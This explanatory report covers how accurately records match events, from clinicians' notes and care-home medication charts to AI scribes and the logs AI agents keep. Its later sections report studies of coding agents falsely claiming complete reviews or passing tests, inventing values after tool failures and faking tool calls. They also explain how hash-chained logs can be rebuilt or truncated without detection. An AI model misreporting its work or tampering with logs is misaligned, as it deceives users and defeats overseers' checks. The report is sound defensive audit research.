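An audit may also improve records without any penalty, by showing people their own mistakes. Schwartz, Peskin and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback on Care*, tried this with 59 doctors and nurse practitioners in New Jersey. (One of the researchers, Saul Weiner, also led the earlier comparison of notes with hidden recordings.) The clinicians agreed to four visits over 18 months from actors posing as patients, but did not know when the actors would come. The actors made 217 visits,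 secretly recorded them and completed a checklist of the care they received.

After two visits, each clinician received a report comparing what they had done with what they had written, and discussed it with a physician by telephone. Two more visits followed. The share of expected care that clinicians provided rose from 46% to 56%. The share of tasks that they recorded but had not performed fell from 18% to 16%, a small fall that was statistically significant after adjustment for differences between cases, clinicians and practices. How often they did something but left it out of the note showed no clear overall change.

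False entries, meaning tasks recorded but not done, may have fallen because clinicians skipped fewer tasks. Relative to tasks that were both done and recorded, the odds of a false entry fell by 26%, while the odds of an honest blank, a task neither done nor recorded, fell by 33%. The ratio of false entries to honest blanks therefore rose by about 10% (0.74 / 0.67 = 1.10). This calculation is rough and the rise could be due to chance, but there is no sign that clinicians became less willing to record skipped tasks as done. As in Indonesia, what people did seems to have moved closer to what they recorded.

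The feedback may not have caused even this much. Every clinician was due to receive it, and Schwartz and colleagues had no comparison group for the notes, so anything else that changed between 2017 and 2019 could have contributed. They did compare insurance claims with those of similar practices, but claims can't be used to check whether a note is true. Suspicion of the actors is a less likely explanation, since clinicians who thought they had seen an actor performed about the same as the rest. The practices had also volunteered, and others might respond less well.

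### How scoring can make records worse

If a regulator scores homes only on how well their records agree with observed events, some managers will look for easy ways to raise the score, such as having staff write less. Suppose a night log has eight timed entries, each describing the resident, and footage confirms six of them, a confirmed share of 75%. If staff instead write "checked regularly, settled" once in the morning, the six visits on the footage are enough to support it, and the confirmed share becomes 100%. The nurse on the next shift learns much less from that entry, as does anyone who later investigates a death.

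Penalizing only one kind of error can push staff towards the other. If false entries bring fines and omissions do not, a cautious nurse will leave out anything she might have trouble proving. In the New Jersey study, the odds that clinicians' notes omitted something they had done for diabetes patients, rather than recording it correctly, nearly tripled after the feedback. Caution might explain this, but the estimate is very imprecise, and clinicians got better at recording the symptoms they had asked about.

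Auditors can discourage vague records by deciding beforehand what an entry must contain, such as a time and a description, and treating an entry without these details as incomplete. They should also report the number and detail of entries alongside the agreement score. If a home's score rises while its entries become fewer and shorter, the record may have become less useful.

An agreement score also doesn't measure the quality of care. If a home leaves a resident unturned all night and writes this down, its record is accurate. Auditors therefore need to report the care they observed alongside the score, or managers will have more reason to improve the paperwork than the care. Inspections can already emphasize paperwork. According to LeadingAge's *OIG Report on Emergency Preparedness Bolster State Survey Agency Guidance for SNFs*, HHS OIG found that guidance for checking nursing homes' emergency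 plans focused more on collecting documents than on assessing what was in them.

### Using findings without blame

Giving the findings to staff and managers only for learning can reduce these pressures. In New Jersey, the insurer that worked with the researchers could not see results for any named clinician or practice, and the practices kept the actors' visits out of their billing and quality figures. A clinician with a bad result therefore had nothing to gain by disputing it or by writing vaguer notes to avoid another. The approach was also fairly cheap, at about $700 per clinician, excluding overheads, for two more visits with feedback and coaching.

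In a purely no-blame audit, *F* is zero, so someone who knowingly invents night checks has no reason to stop. The audit may still help people who tick boxes by habit or overlook prefilled text. Auditors also cannot promise confidentiality if they find a resident in danger.

A home could instead stop reprimanding staff for honest gaps but still punish invented entries. In the earlier example, a 20-euro reprimand for a blank box raised the audit probability needed to deter invented entries from 4% to 14%. Without the reprimand, the required probability would return to 4%. Staff who ran out of time could then leave the box empty and explain why, and the manager would find out which checks nobody had time to make.

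## Do electronic and tamper-evident logs solve the problem?

Electronic logs solve part of the problem. They can show when somebody made an entry, and well-designed ones can show whether anyone changed it afterwards. But staff can sign an electronic chart for a dose they never gave, and an event that nobody entered won't be in the log. AI software that writes records from recordings also makes both kinds of error, adding events that didn't happen and omitting ones that did.

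### Electronic medication charts

*The impact of a hospital electronic prescribing and medication administration system* (Jheeta and Franklin, 2017) studied a 14-bed London ward for older patients as it replaced paper charts with electronic ones. A pharmacist watched the 8 a.m. medicines round about every five days, 15 times before the change and 15 times after. Records did not match what the pharmacist saw for 5 of 460 doses (1.1%) on paper and 18 of 557 (3.2%) on the electronic system. In 14 of those 18 cases, a nurse had signed for a dose that the patient did not get. In two others, the nurse gave the dose without signing, and in the remaining two, the nurse neither gave the dose nor recorded why.

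The increase is statistically significant (*p* = 0.04), but less certain than it looks. The article's breakdown of the mismatches on paper charts adds up to six, not five, and with six the same test gives a *p* of about 0.07. The test also treats doses as independent, although the pharmacist generally watched one nurse per visit, so one nurse's habits could account for several mismatches. A separate analysis found no change over time, but it covered too few doses to detect anything but a large change. The study is decent evidence that nurses still sign for doses they haven't given when the chart is electronic, but its evidence that this becomes three times as common is weak.

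The pharmacist did see how the new system could produce false entries. On paper charts, nurses dotted the box when they prepared a dose and signed only after the patient had swallowed it. The electronic chart had no equivalent of the dot, and some nurses signed when they had prepared the dose. If the patient then refused it, the software had no simple "undo" button, and nurses often left the entry as it was. Jheeta and Franklin also suspect that nurses felt watched because the system stored exact times. This might explain why some signed on time for a medicine that wasn't available and made a note to give it later. They suggest that the software could record preparation and administration separately, as the paper charts did.

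### What barcode scans and time stamps prove

In hospitals with barcode systems, a nurse scans the medicine's package and the patient's wristband, and software checks both against the prescription. A scan is good evidence that somebody held those two codes in front of a scanner, but it doesn't show that the patient swallowed the tablet or was even there. *I know I shouldn't but …* (Debono, Greenfield and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier reports of nurses who scanned a copy of the code from a sticker or a sheet of paper.

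Nurses can routinely depart from the scanning procedure. At four Dutch hospitals, van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues (2020, *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*) used disguised observation to record how nurses gave 5,793 doses. The nurses worked around the procedure in at least one way for 62.7% of the doses. Some did not scan at all, some scanned well before giving the medicine, and some scanned medicines for several patients together. The odds of a workaround were more than five times as high on shifts with at least six patients per nurse as on shifts with five or fewer.

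Nurses on a British ward did better, scanning 243 of 294 doses (83%) before giving them, according to *An Evaluation of the Impact of Barcode Patient and Medication Scanning*. About 13% of doses had no barcode the scanner could read, so a missing scan is not good evidence of a missed dose.

A time stamp shows when somebody pressed a button, provided the clock was right, and that can differ from the time of the event. At the two Australian hospitals where Debono and colleagues observed 91 shifts, some nurses gave medicines from a printout and signed the electronic chart before or afterwards. Some staff denied that workarounds happened, although the researchers saw them regularly, so an auditor who only asks staff how they use the system may get the wrong answer.

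Recorded times usually differ only slightly from observed times. *Model-informed precision dosing of vancomycin in clinical practice* describes observers on two hospital wards who noted when nurses gave medicines and took blood samples. The nurses were not told that the accuracy of the record was under study. The recorded time was within 15 minutes of the observed time for 128 of 143 doses (90%) and 85 of 105 blood samples (81%), though some entries were off by as much as 67 minutes. An auditor who allowed a gap of only 15 minutes would have failed to match about one dose in ten to its record.

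### Notes written by AI

An AI scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note, which the doctor is supposed to check and sign. Scribes are easier to test than doctors, because researchers can play the same recording to several products and compare each note with the recording.

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations, none with real patients, through three commercial scribes. AI models searched the resulting 565 notes for possible errors. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each one, and a third settled disagreements. At least one error survived in 177 notes (31.3%). The surviving errors included 143 omissions, 181 additions of things that nobody had said or done, and 207 details that the scribe recorded wrongly. These counts include duplicates, because several searches could find the same mistake.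 The researchers estimate that there were about 265 distinct errors.

Some of the additions resemble the unsupported examinations in emergency doctors' notes, but nobody needs an observer to know that these are false. Two of the products recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations. In one call, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient but could not, yet the note included an examination section describing the rash. Another note recorded that a thumb splint had been fitted, although the clinician had mentioned it by mistake and immediately corrected the error.

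The figure of 31.3% depends heavily on how strict the checkers were. On a sample of 115 notes, one model found errors in 27.8% when told to reject any doubtful finding, and in 96.5% when told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. Two clinicians reviewed separate samples and upheld 20 of 21 and 12 of 12 of the errors that the checkers had kept, so few of these were false alarms. But the clinicians also thought that all 13 of the rejected errors they saw were genuine, which suggests that the strict count is too low. It may undercount omissions in particular, since a checker can easily confirm that a note contains an invented fact but has to judge whether a missing fact belonged there. In other audits that Fox and colleagues cite, omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors, compared with 23% in their own.

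However, the study gave the scribes no access to a patient record, which raised the share of notes with an error. They sometimes made up a name, sex or date that a connected system might have supplied. Leaving out invented identities and dates lowers that share to 24.8%.

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes a test of 20 AI scribes that the province had approved for doctors. Each vendor received the same two simulated recordings, and medical evaluators read the resulting notes. The notes from 17 products left out key details about the patients' mental health in at least one test. Nine products invented content, such as a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned, and 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. The products may be less accurate than these results suggest, because the evaluators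 did not watch the vendors produce the notes. Vendors signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, but nothing stopped them from running a recording several times and submitting the best one. Accuracy counted for only 4% of a vendor's score, with no minimum, so a product could score zero on accuracy and still win approval.

Overall quality ratings can hide such errors. In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (2025) played four simulated visits to six AI scribes. They rated all six good to excellent, even though omissions were common and no scribe was consistently free of errors.

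A sound recording is also an incomplete record of a visit. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, researchers tested a scribe on 100 simulated interviews about patients' medicines, with 2,160 details to record. With video, the scribe omitted 10 details and recorded 36 wrongly. With sound alone, it omitted 358. Its accuracy on the strength and form of medicines also fell from 97% to 28%, presumably because people often show a package without reading the label aloud. A note could therefore match a sound recording perfectly and still omit details of the visit.

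Doctors' own notes also contain omissions and errors. *Accuracy and Safety of an AI Ambient Scribe* compared AI notes with handwritten ones for 49 visits at a South African hospital, and estimated that serious omissions and inventions were at least five times as frequent in the handwritten notes. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* found a smaller difference in 18 pairs of notes. The AI notes scored higher for thoroughness (4.56 out of 5, against 3.94) and slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 against 4.83). Both samples are small, but they suggest that a hospital could get more complete records by adopting an AI scribe, at least where doctors write short notes by hand.

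Using AI to check the notes of AI scribes works much better for invented content than for omissions. In a companion study, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*) made 500 pairs of notes that differed by a single error and asked AI models to score them. Across eight ways of asking, the models scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission, where guessing would give 50%.

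The models did better when told to list the facts in the transcript first and then look for each one in the note. Auditors call this tracing, while reading the note for faults is closer to vouching. Even so, the more sensitive of two methods that worked this way flagged only 36.9% of the notes with an omission, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete notes.

### How a hash chain protects a log

Software can make a log tamper-evident, meaning that later changes can be detected. The usual method is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing even one character gives a completely different fingerprint. In a chain, each entry also contains the fingerprint of the entry before it. The table shows a medicines chart with three entries. Its fingerprints are cut to three characters (a common standard, SHA-256, uses 64).

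| Entry | Text | Previous entry's fingerprint | This entry's fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20:00, Mrs Adams, 5 mg given | none | a41 |
| 2 | 20:05, Mr Brown, 10 mg given | a41 | 7c9 |
| 3 | 20:10, Mrs Clark, refused | 7c9 | e20 |

Suppose somebody later changes Mrs Adams's dose to 10 mg. The fingerprint of entry 1 changes, perhaps to b58, but entry 2 still contains a41. Anyone who recalculates the fingerprint of entry 1 will see that it no longer matches the one in entry 2.

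A careful forger would then put b58 into entry 2. That changes entry 2's fingerprint, so the forger also has to update entry 3, which makes the whole chain consistent again. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) reports tests in which adding an entry to a chain typically took about 48 millionths of a second, so a forger could rebuild 10,000 entries in about half a second. A digital signature on each entry won't prevent this if the forger has the signing key, as the organisation that keeps the log usually does.

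The remedy is a checkpoint, a copy of the latest fingerprint that another party holds. If the home had sent e20 to its regulator at the end of the shift, the rebuilt chain would end in a different fingerprint and the regulator would know that someone had changed the log.

Deleting the newest entries is even easier. If somebody deletes entry 3, entries 1 and 2 are still consistent with each other, and the shortened log contains no trace of a third. Bindschaedler and colleagues edited or deleted entries at ten positions in a 10,000-entry log. Checking the chain alone detected the change at nine positions but not at the final entry, because no later entry contains its fingerprint.

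A checkpoint protects only the entries made before it. Zhou (2026), in *CATP*, tested a log of 600 entries with an outside checkpoint at entry 400. The checkpoint revealed the deletion when the log was cut back to 350 entries, but not when it was cut back to 550, because the first 400 entries were still intact.

Frequent checkpoints shorten this gap but cost more. Bindschaedler and colleagues published their checkpoints on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls. They estimated that with one event a second, a checkpoint every 100 entries would leave at most 100 seconds unprotected and cost about $2.30 per 100,000 entries. A checkpoint every ten entries would cut the gap to ten seconds and cost about $23. Outside checkpoints also stop an organisation from showing each auditor a different version of its log, which auditors could not detect by testing each version on its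 own.

In a care home, a nightly checkpoint would provide some of the benefit of a surprise visit. A manager who learned of an audit a week ahead could no longer fill in last month's missing signatures without the regulator finding out. But a nurse could still sign tonight for a dose she hadn't given, and the chain would protect that false entry from later changes, as it does any other entry.

Software can also lose information before it calculates a fingerprint. Zhou tested a program that records the commands of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and found that the program joined the parts of a command with spaces. A command to delete one file called "old notes" would therefore produce the same log entry as a command to delete two files called "old" and "notes", and no later check of the chain could show which one the agent had given.

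### Why a sealed log cannot show that it is complete

Bindschaedler and colleagues say they did not design their system to ensure that logs are complete. An event that never reaches the recorder leaves no gap in the chain, because the software calculates fingerprints only for the entries it receives. Zhao proves that better cryptography cannot fix this.

The proof is about claims that every action of some kind followed a stated policy. An auditor can reach three verdicts on such a claim. It is contradicted if the records establish that at least one action broke the policy. It is supported if they establish that the auditor has seen every relevant action and that each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor should name the missing record.

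Suppose a firm claims that a person approved every email its AI agent sent. The earlier argument about two identical medicines charts extends to this case.

1. In one possible history, the agent sends emails A and B. A person approved both, and the log has an entry for each.
2. In another, the agent sends A and B with the same approvals, and also sends C, which nobody approved. The log has no entry for C.
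3. The two logs contain exactly the same entries. Their fingerprints and signatures are therefore the same, and so are any checkpoints that an outsider holds.
4. As with the two charts, a rule that reads only the log must give the same verdict for both histories, so a sound rule (one that is never wrong) has to answer "undecidable".

The same reasoning applies to a log of any length in which every entry complies, since there could always be one more email that nobody logged. A sealed log can therefore help to contradict a claim if it contains a violation, but it can never confirm a claim by itself. Zhao cites a supporting experiment in which a hash chain flagged none of the omissions and false entries that researchers planted in an agent's log.

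Zhao assumes that the audited party never invents entries and cannot forge anyone else's records. Allowing forgery would only make completeness harder to confirm.

### Four emails and three log entries

Zhao illustrates the verdicts with an invented firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm says that a person approves every external email, which is too vague to test because it gives no period and doesn't define approval. Zhao narrows the claim to every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March. It requires a signed-in person to have approved each email's recipient and attachment before the agent sent it.

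Three different parties write the records. The agent writes a signed, hash-chained log. Another team runs an authorization server that logs the approvals. All external email must pass through the mail gateway, which logs each delivery. The gateway logged four emails with attachments from the agent's account in March, but the agent's log has only three.

| Email | In the agent's log? | Approval in the server's log? | Verdict on the email |
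|---|---|---|---|
| To an approved recipient, 4 March | Yes | Yes | Complied |
| To a press address, 6 March | Yes | No, and that log is complete | Broke the policy |
| Sent in an hour for which the server's log is lost | Yes | Unknown | Undecidable |
| Extra email on the gateway | No | No | Undecidable |

All three records of the 4 March email are consistent. The gateway calculated a fingerprint of the attachment it delivered, and this matches the fingerprint of the file the person approved, so nobody swapped the file in between.

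The agent's log for the press email shows that somebody clicked "confirm" in the agent's chat window, but the policy requires an approval on the authorization server, and the server has none. The click is weaker evidence because the agent's own software recorded it. Neither kind of approval would show that the person had read the attachment or understood what they were agreeing to.

Either the agent or a person using the same account could have sent the extra email. If the agent sent it, the email either bypassed the log or was lost from it, and the log's completeness for March is 75% (three of four). If a person sent it, the email falls outside the claim and the log is 100% complete. The signatures and fingerprints are valid in both cases. The auditor could distinguish the two cases if the gateway had also recorded which program sent each message. An email from the agent without an approval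 would then be a second violation, provided the server's log was complete for that period.

The press email contradicts the claim about March anyway. Without that email, the claim could not be settled until somebody resolved the other two doubtful cases.

### How far to trust the gateway

The verdicts depend on assumptions about the outside records. To contradict the claim, the auditor needs an accurate gateway log and a complete approval log, since an approval missing from a damaged log may still have been given. To support the claim, the auditor also needs to know that no email could bypass the gateway. If the agent could use webmail or upload the attachment to a public folder, the document could have left the firm without appearing in even a perfect gateway log.

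In the example, the gateway and the authorization server belong to the same firm as the agent, though different teams run them. That protects against a careless or dishonest team, but a director with authority over all three could order changes to every record. An outside auditor might reasonably want the gateway's log, or at least checkpoints from it, to go straight to another company.

Zhao invented the records and ran no agent, so the example shows how to reason about such evidence but doesn't measure how often real logs fail. It does suggest that firms should send important actions through a gateway that the agent does not control and that keeps its own log. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest adding hardware that lets an outsider check that the gateway is running the published program. This would make it harder for a firm to secretly switch off the recording, though they have not built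 it.

Care homes could apply the same rule to some events. If every tablet came from a locked cabinet whose log went directly to the pharmacy, an auditor could compare that log with the signed chart for every night of the year. Like a tablet count, this comparison would not show who took the tablets, and staff could bypass the cabinet by using medicines that a family brought in. A fall or a shove involves no logged step like opening the cabinet, so an auditor still needs a witness, a camera or an injury that somebody outside the home has recorded.

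## Who can check the log an AI agent keeps of its own work?

An outsider can check an AI agent's log only by comparing it with someone else's record of the same run, and such records are rare. The log usually comes from the harness, the software that runs the agent, much as a medicines chart comes from the staff who gave the medicines. Researchers have found that agents often report work they did not do, and that at least one widely used harness leaves some of the agent's actions out of the log.

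### How an agent run becomes a log

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug that makes a test fail. The harness sends an AI model this request and a list of tools the model may use. The model replies with text about its plans and a tool call, which is a structured request to do something, such as open a file. The harness opens the file and sends back its contents, and the model replies with its next call. This repeats until the model sends a closing message, perhaps reporting that it has fixed the bug and all the tests pass. Along the way, the harness saves the messages, tool calls and outputs in a file called the log.

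An entry's value as evidence depends on what produced it. The model's statements show only what it wrote. Tool outputs, such as test results, are better evidence because they come from other programs, but the harness records them and could shorten, change or omit them. The strongest evidence comes from outside the harness, such as the operating system's list of programs that ran or the AI company's own copy of the messages.

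If an agent says the tests passed but never ran them, an auditor with a reliable log can catch this by looking for the test run. A harness that drops or alters entries is harder to catch because the log itself is wrong. It can also make an honest agent look dishonest, because if the harness loses the entry for tests the agent did run, the auditor will find no record to support the agent's claim.

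### When agents misreport their work

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, describe a case from a real programming session. A user's database was missing some tables, and the agent added code that it said would make sure they existed. The user restarted the server, got the same errors and complained. The agent then re-examined its code and found that the code discarded every instruction to the database, because each block of instructions began with a comment, so the tables had not been created.

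To find out how common such reports are, Yang and colleagues randomly sampled 500 sessions from a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. They took at most one report of work from each session, which gave them 435. Of these, 162 (37%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim. Some of those claims may have been true, because the researchers also counted claims that went beyond the evidence in the log.

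One researcher labelled the reports and another checked the labels, which is a weaker test than having two people label them separately. Research on AI agents that write scientific papers has a similar weakness. According to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), the evidence that these agents' reports are unreliable comes almost entirely from expert review or a single AI judge.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, studied a narrower kind of false report that is easier to measure. They asked agents built on 12 AI models to review sets of files in which the researchers had planted defects. One task, for example, was to look for security problems in a billing service. They counted a file as opened if even one line found only in that file reached the model, so an agent that skimmed every file would pass. Another AI model then judged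 whether each agent's report claimed a complete review.

| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32% |
| Left files unopened and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58% |
| Left files unopened and did not mention it | 213 | 42% |
| Left files unopened and admitted it | 152 | 77% |

Agents left at least one file unopened in 774 of the 1,140 runs (68%). In 622 of those 774 (80%), the report was misleading because it either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. The share of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. The agents that admitted the gap missed the most defects, but their users knew that someone still had to check the remaining files.

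These rates should not be applied to all work by agents. The researchers used only five tasks, and made them demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce false reports. But models that recognise a test may behave better than usual, so the rate on similar work outside a test could be higher.

Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that look successful, since whoever scores the work often can't tell a finished task from a convincing summary. They did not test this, but OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its earlier model o3. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still claimed a complete review in 48% of the runs where they left files unopened.

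Developers could prevent many false reports about failed tools more simply, by making sure the tools return a clear error when they fail. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that when a tool failed, agents stated a value they did not have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. Agents reported the failure honestly when the tool's response indicated it.

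Checking an agent's report against its log works only if the agent cannot tamper with the log. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated an incident in which agents tried to cheat on a test (cited by Smyth and colleagues). It found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts.

### When the harness loses entries

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked whether someone who was not present at a run could check the log that the harness wrote. They first examined 16 agent frameworks with public source code and found that none kept a log that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. The best three kept a log that the software only ever added to, and one of these had a checksum that the software calculated itself.

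An AI model made these judgements and had to quote the file and line behind each one. A model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16 frameworks and also found none that qualified. People rechecked only the verdict the two models disagreed on. The survey excludes products without public source code, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, so it can't show what logs they keep.

One of the 16, SWE-agent, accepts only one tool call per reply. If a model sends several, SWE-agent rejects the whole reply and prompts the model to send one. It saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues ran an unmodified copy 28 times with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The model made 412 tool calls, and 37 of them were missing from the logs, affecting 19 runs. The model had sent 21 of the missing calls alongside others, and another 14 contained a setting that SWE-agent does not accept. The researchers could not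 explain the other two.

SWE-agent had rejected nearly all of the missing calls, so the log probably wasn't missing any changes to files. But an auditor may also need to know what an agent tried to do. If one of the rejected calls had been an attempt to delete a customer database, the log would not have shown it.

The loss also depended on the model. The researchers' automatic checks found misleading logs in 4 of 28 SWE-agent runs with Claude Sonnet 5, 12 of 28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 15 of 28 with GPT-5.5. The checks missed four of the 19 incomplete GPT-5.5 logs. A firm that switches models could therefore get a less complete log without changing its logging software.

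The checks found that 33 of 365 unaltered logs from five harnesses (9%) would mislead a reader. SWE-agent produced 31 of these, and the other four harnesses produced two between them. A reader cannot tell from a log alone whether it is one of the 33.

### What a reader can learn from the log

Dai and colleagues also tested how much a careful reader could learn from a log. Five harnesses each ran 14 short programming tasks twice with Claude Sonnet 5, for 140 runs. Three AI models then read the logs. They also received the output of the failing test before the run and the changes to the code by the end, both from outside the harness.

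| Reader | Named the fault | Evidence it called corroborated | Evidence that was corroborated | Altered logs it flagged | Unaltered logs it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 87% | 69% | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 94% | 48% | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 96% | 41% | 85% | 42% |

The readers were good at finding the fault the agent had worked on. When given only the final code, none identified it in more than 17% of runs. Claude Sonnet 5 may have had an advantage in reading runs it had driven itself, but it still identified the fault in 83% and 88% of runs driven by two other models.

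The readers were much worse at judging their own evidence. They had to quote the passages that supported their answers and say whether each was corroborated, meaning that it rested on something other than the agent's own words. A fixed rule then identified who had written each passage. In one log, a tool's output confirmed that a test file was unchanged, and the agent then wrote that all checks had passed. Only the tool's output counts as corroborated. All three readers overestimated the corroborated share of their evidence by 18 to 55 percentage points.

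Even the lower figures are too high, because they include tool output that the harness filed. Only 16% to 22% of the passages came from outside the harness, but that share was bound to be low because the readers had just two outside documents to quote.

For the last two columns of the table, the researchers took 115 logs and altered a copy of each by removing, rewriting or inventing one entry. They refined the changes until an AI model that saw both versions side by side picked the altered one 57.5% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. The readers then saw one version at a time.

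Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged the most altered logs, but it raised so many false alarms that an auditor would get little use from it. At the rates observed, if 100 out of 1,000 logs were altered, Gemini would flag 85 of them and about 375 unaltered ones, so fewer than one in five of the logs it flagged would be altered. Claude Sonnet 5 would flag 49 of the 100 altered logs and about 47 unaltered ones. Twenty human volunteers did no better. Three of them judged each log, and by majority vote they flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the unaltered ones.

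Omissions were especially hard to detect. In another test, the researchers modified a harness to omit one of the model's replies from the log in each of 14 runs. They asked two of the readers directly whether each log was faithful. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 7 of these 14 logs as unfaithful, but also flagged 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro flagged 8 of the 14, and 11 of 14 faithful ones. The harness's hash chain did not detect the omissions either. The proof about completeness showed that no reader can detect an omission that leaves no trace.

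### A ledger outside the harness

Dai and colleagues' remedy is a second record that the harness cannot write to. Every harness has to send messages to the model and act on the computer, so the researchers recorded both. A relay copied every message between the harness and the model, and a monitor noted each program that started and each file that changed.

A program then compared the two in both directions, tracing messages from the ledger to the log and vouching log entries against the ledger. This comparison does not depend on a reader's judgement, which is important because giving the ledger to the AI readers barely changed how often they named the fault. (The researchers did not ask them to look for alterations with it.)

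Some log entries have no match in the ledger for innocent reasons. A harness may add a note of its own, or the entry may be the output of the last tool call, which never goes back to the model and so doesn't pass through the relay. The program therefore needs a list of exemptions, and the false alarm rate depends heavily on what is on the list.

The researchers tested the method on one log at a time, without the original for comparison, as an auditor would have to use it. The first test used 115 altered logs from DeepSeek V4 Pro runs that had not been used to develop the rules. The second used 66 altered logs from new GPT-5.5 runs, which began after the researchers had fixed every rule and exemption.

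| Alteration | Found in the first test | Found in the second test |
|---|---|---|
| Entry removed | 43 of 44 | 29 of 30 |
| Entry invented | 38 of 43 | 19 of 19 |
| Entry rewritten | 28 of 28 | 16 of 17 |
| All | 109 of 115 | 64 of 66 |

False alarms are harder to judge in the first test. With only the exemptions the researchers had named beforehand, the program wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs (32%). Most of these false alarms involved the final tool output, which the researchers had exempted for one harness but not for two others that behaved the same way. With the exemptions they added after reading the logs, the program wrongly flagged only one, but that figure is too favourable because they tested the new exemptions on the same logs.

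The second test avoids this problem, and the program flagged none of its 84 unaltered logs. By the rule of three, the false alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.6%, or somewhat higher because the runs shared 14 tasks and three harnesses. The researchers later tried the same fixed rules on the other two harnesses, where the program found 52 of 56 alterations and again raised no false alarms.

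A program that never flagged anything would also have no false alarms, so the researchers tested whether the rules were too loose. They compared 199 unaltered logs with the ledger of a different run, and the program flagged every one.

These false alarm figures cover only the search for invented or rewritten entries. When the program traced messages from the ledger to the 84 unaltered logs, it found omissions in 15. These omissions were real, because SWE-agent had dropped the tool calls without anybody's interference. Dai and colleagues first discovered that fault by running this comparison on unaltered logs.

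### What the ledger can miss

Each exemption can let a false entry go unnoticed. In the second test, the program missed only one rewritten entry, a final tool output changed to show that a failed test had passed. The monitor records whether the test program reported success or failure, which would contradict that entry, but it does not keep the rest of the output.

The relay has a similar weakness. If a harness gives the model the same false information that it writes in the log, the log and the relay's record will agree. The researchers staged this in 11 runs by reporting a failed test as passed. The monitor's record of how the test program ended exposed the false report in all 11, with no false alarms in 14 ordinary runs. An auditor therefore needs both parts of the ledger, the relay's record and the monitor's.

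Like the mail gateway described earlier, the method assumes that the firm running the ledger is honest. One protection is the AI company's copy of the messages, which the firm cannot edit. In the second test, OpenAI's stored copies of all 708 calls matched the ledger exactly. But for the two harnesses added later, OpenAI returned copies of only about 73% of the calls, so an auditor cannot count on this backup.

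The tests covered five harnesses and 14 tasks, with no run longer than seven minutes. Many agents work for hours and produce much longer logs, and nobody has shown that the same rules would work as well on those. The researchers used their own software to make the alterations, and a dishonest firm might make different ones. Deliberate attempts to evade the checks exposed one gap, which the researchers then closed.

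Delay and storage space are unlikely to be the main obstacles. The relay typically delayed each call by about a thousandth of a second. The ledger took up 2.8 times as much space as the logs, mostly because two of the harnesses rewrite their whole log at every step and the researchers kept every version.

An outside record can also test what the agent says about its own work. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, by Vispute and Kadam of Oracle (2026), describes a system in which an agent records each action, its reasons for taking it and what it concluded. Separate recorders capture the tool calls, typed commands and file changes, and a program compares the two accounts. The paper gives the example of an agent that reported searching the Montreal region when it had sent a request for Ashburn. Testing the harness's log alone would not reveal this error, because the log might have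 recorded the request perfectly. The system cannot check the agent's stated reasons, because nothing outside the agent records them. Vispute and Kadam have not yet published error rates.

### Action coverage and record fidelity

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measures of how well a log records an agent's policy-relevant actions. These are actions an auditor might need to judge, such as database queries, file changes and approvals.

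The action coverage rate is the share of these actions for which the log contains at least one detail. It is a lenient measure of completeness, since an entry that gives only the name of a tool counts.

Record fidelity measures how completely the log describes the actions it covers. For each covered action, the auditor lists the details needed to reconstruct its effect and calculates what share of them the log contains. Record fidelity is the average of these shares.

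Suppose an agent takes ten relevant actions while handling customer complaints, and the auditor needs to know the tool, input, output and time for each.

| Actions | Number | Details in the log | Share of details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a customer's file | 5 | All four | 100% |
| Search the database | 2 | Tool and time | 50% |
| Send an email | 1 | Tool only | 25% |
| Issue a refund | 2 | None | Not covered |

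The log covers eight of the ten actions, so action coverage is 80%. Record fidelity is (5 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.25) / 8 = 6.25 / 8, or 78%.

An auditor should look at both figures, because a developer could raise record fidelity by logging less. If the harness stopped recording the searches and the email, fidelity would rise to 100% while coverage fell to 50%. Coverage can also mislead, because it weights every action equally. In this example, the log omits both refunds, which are probably the most important actions. Nian and colleagues do not say what scores would be good enough, and they have not yet done a full audit of a working system.

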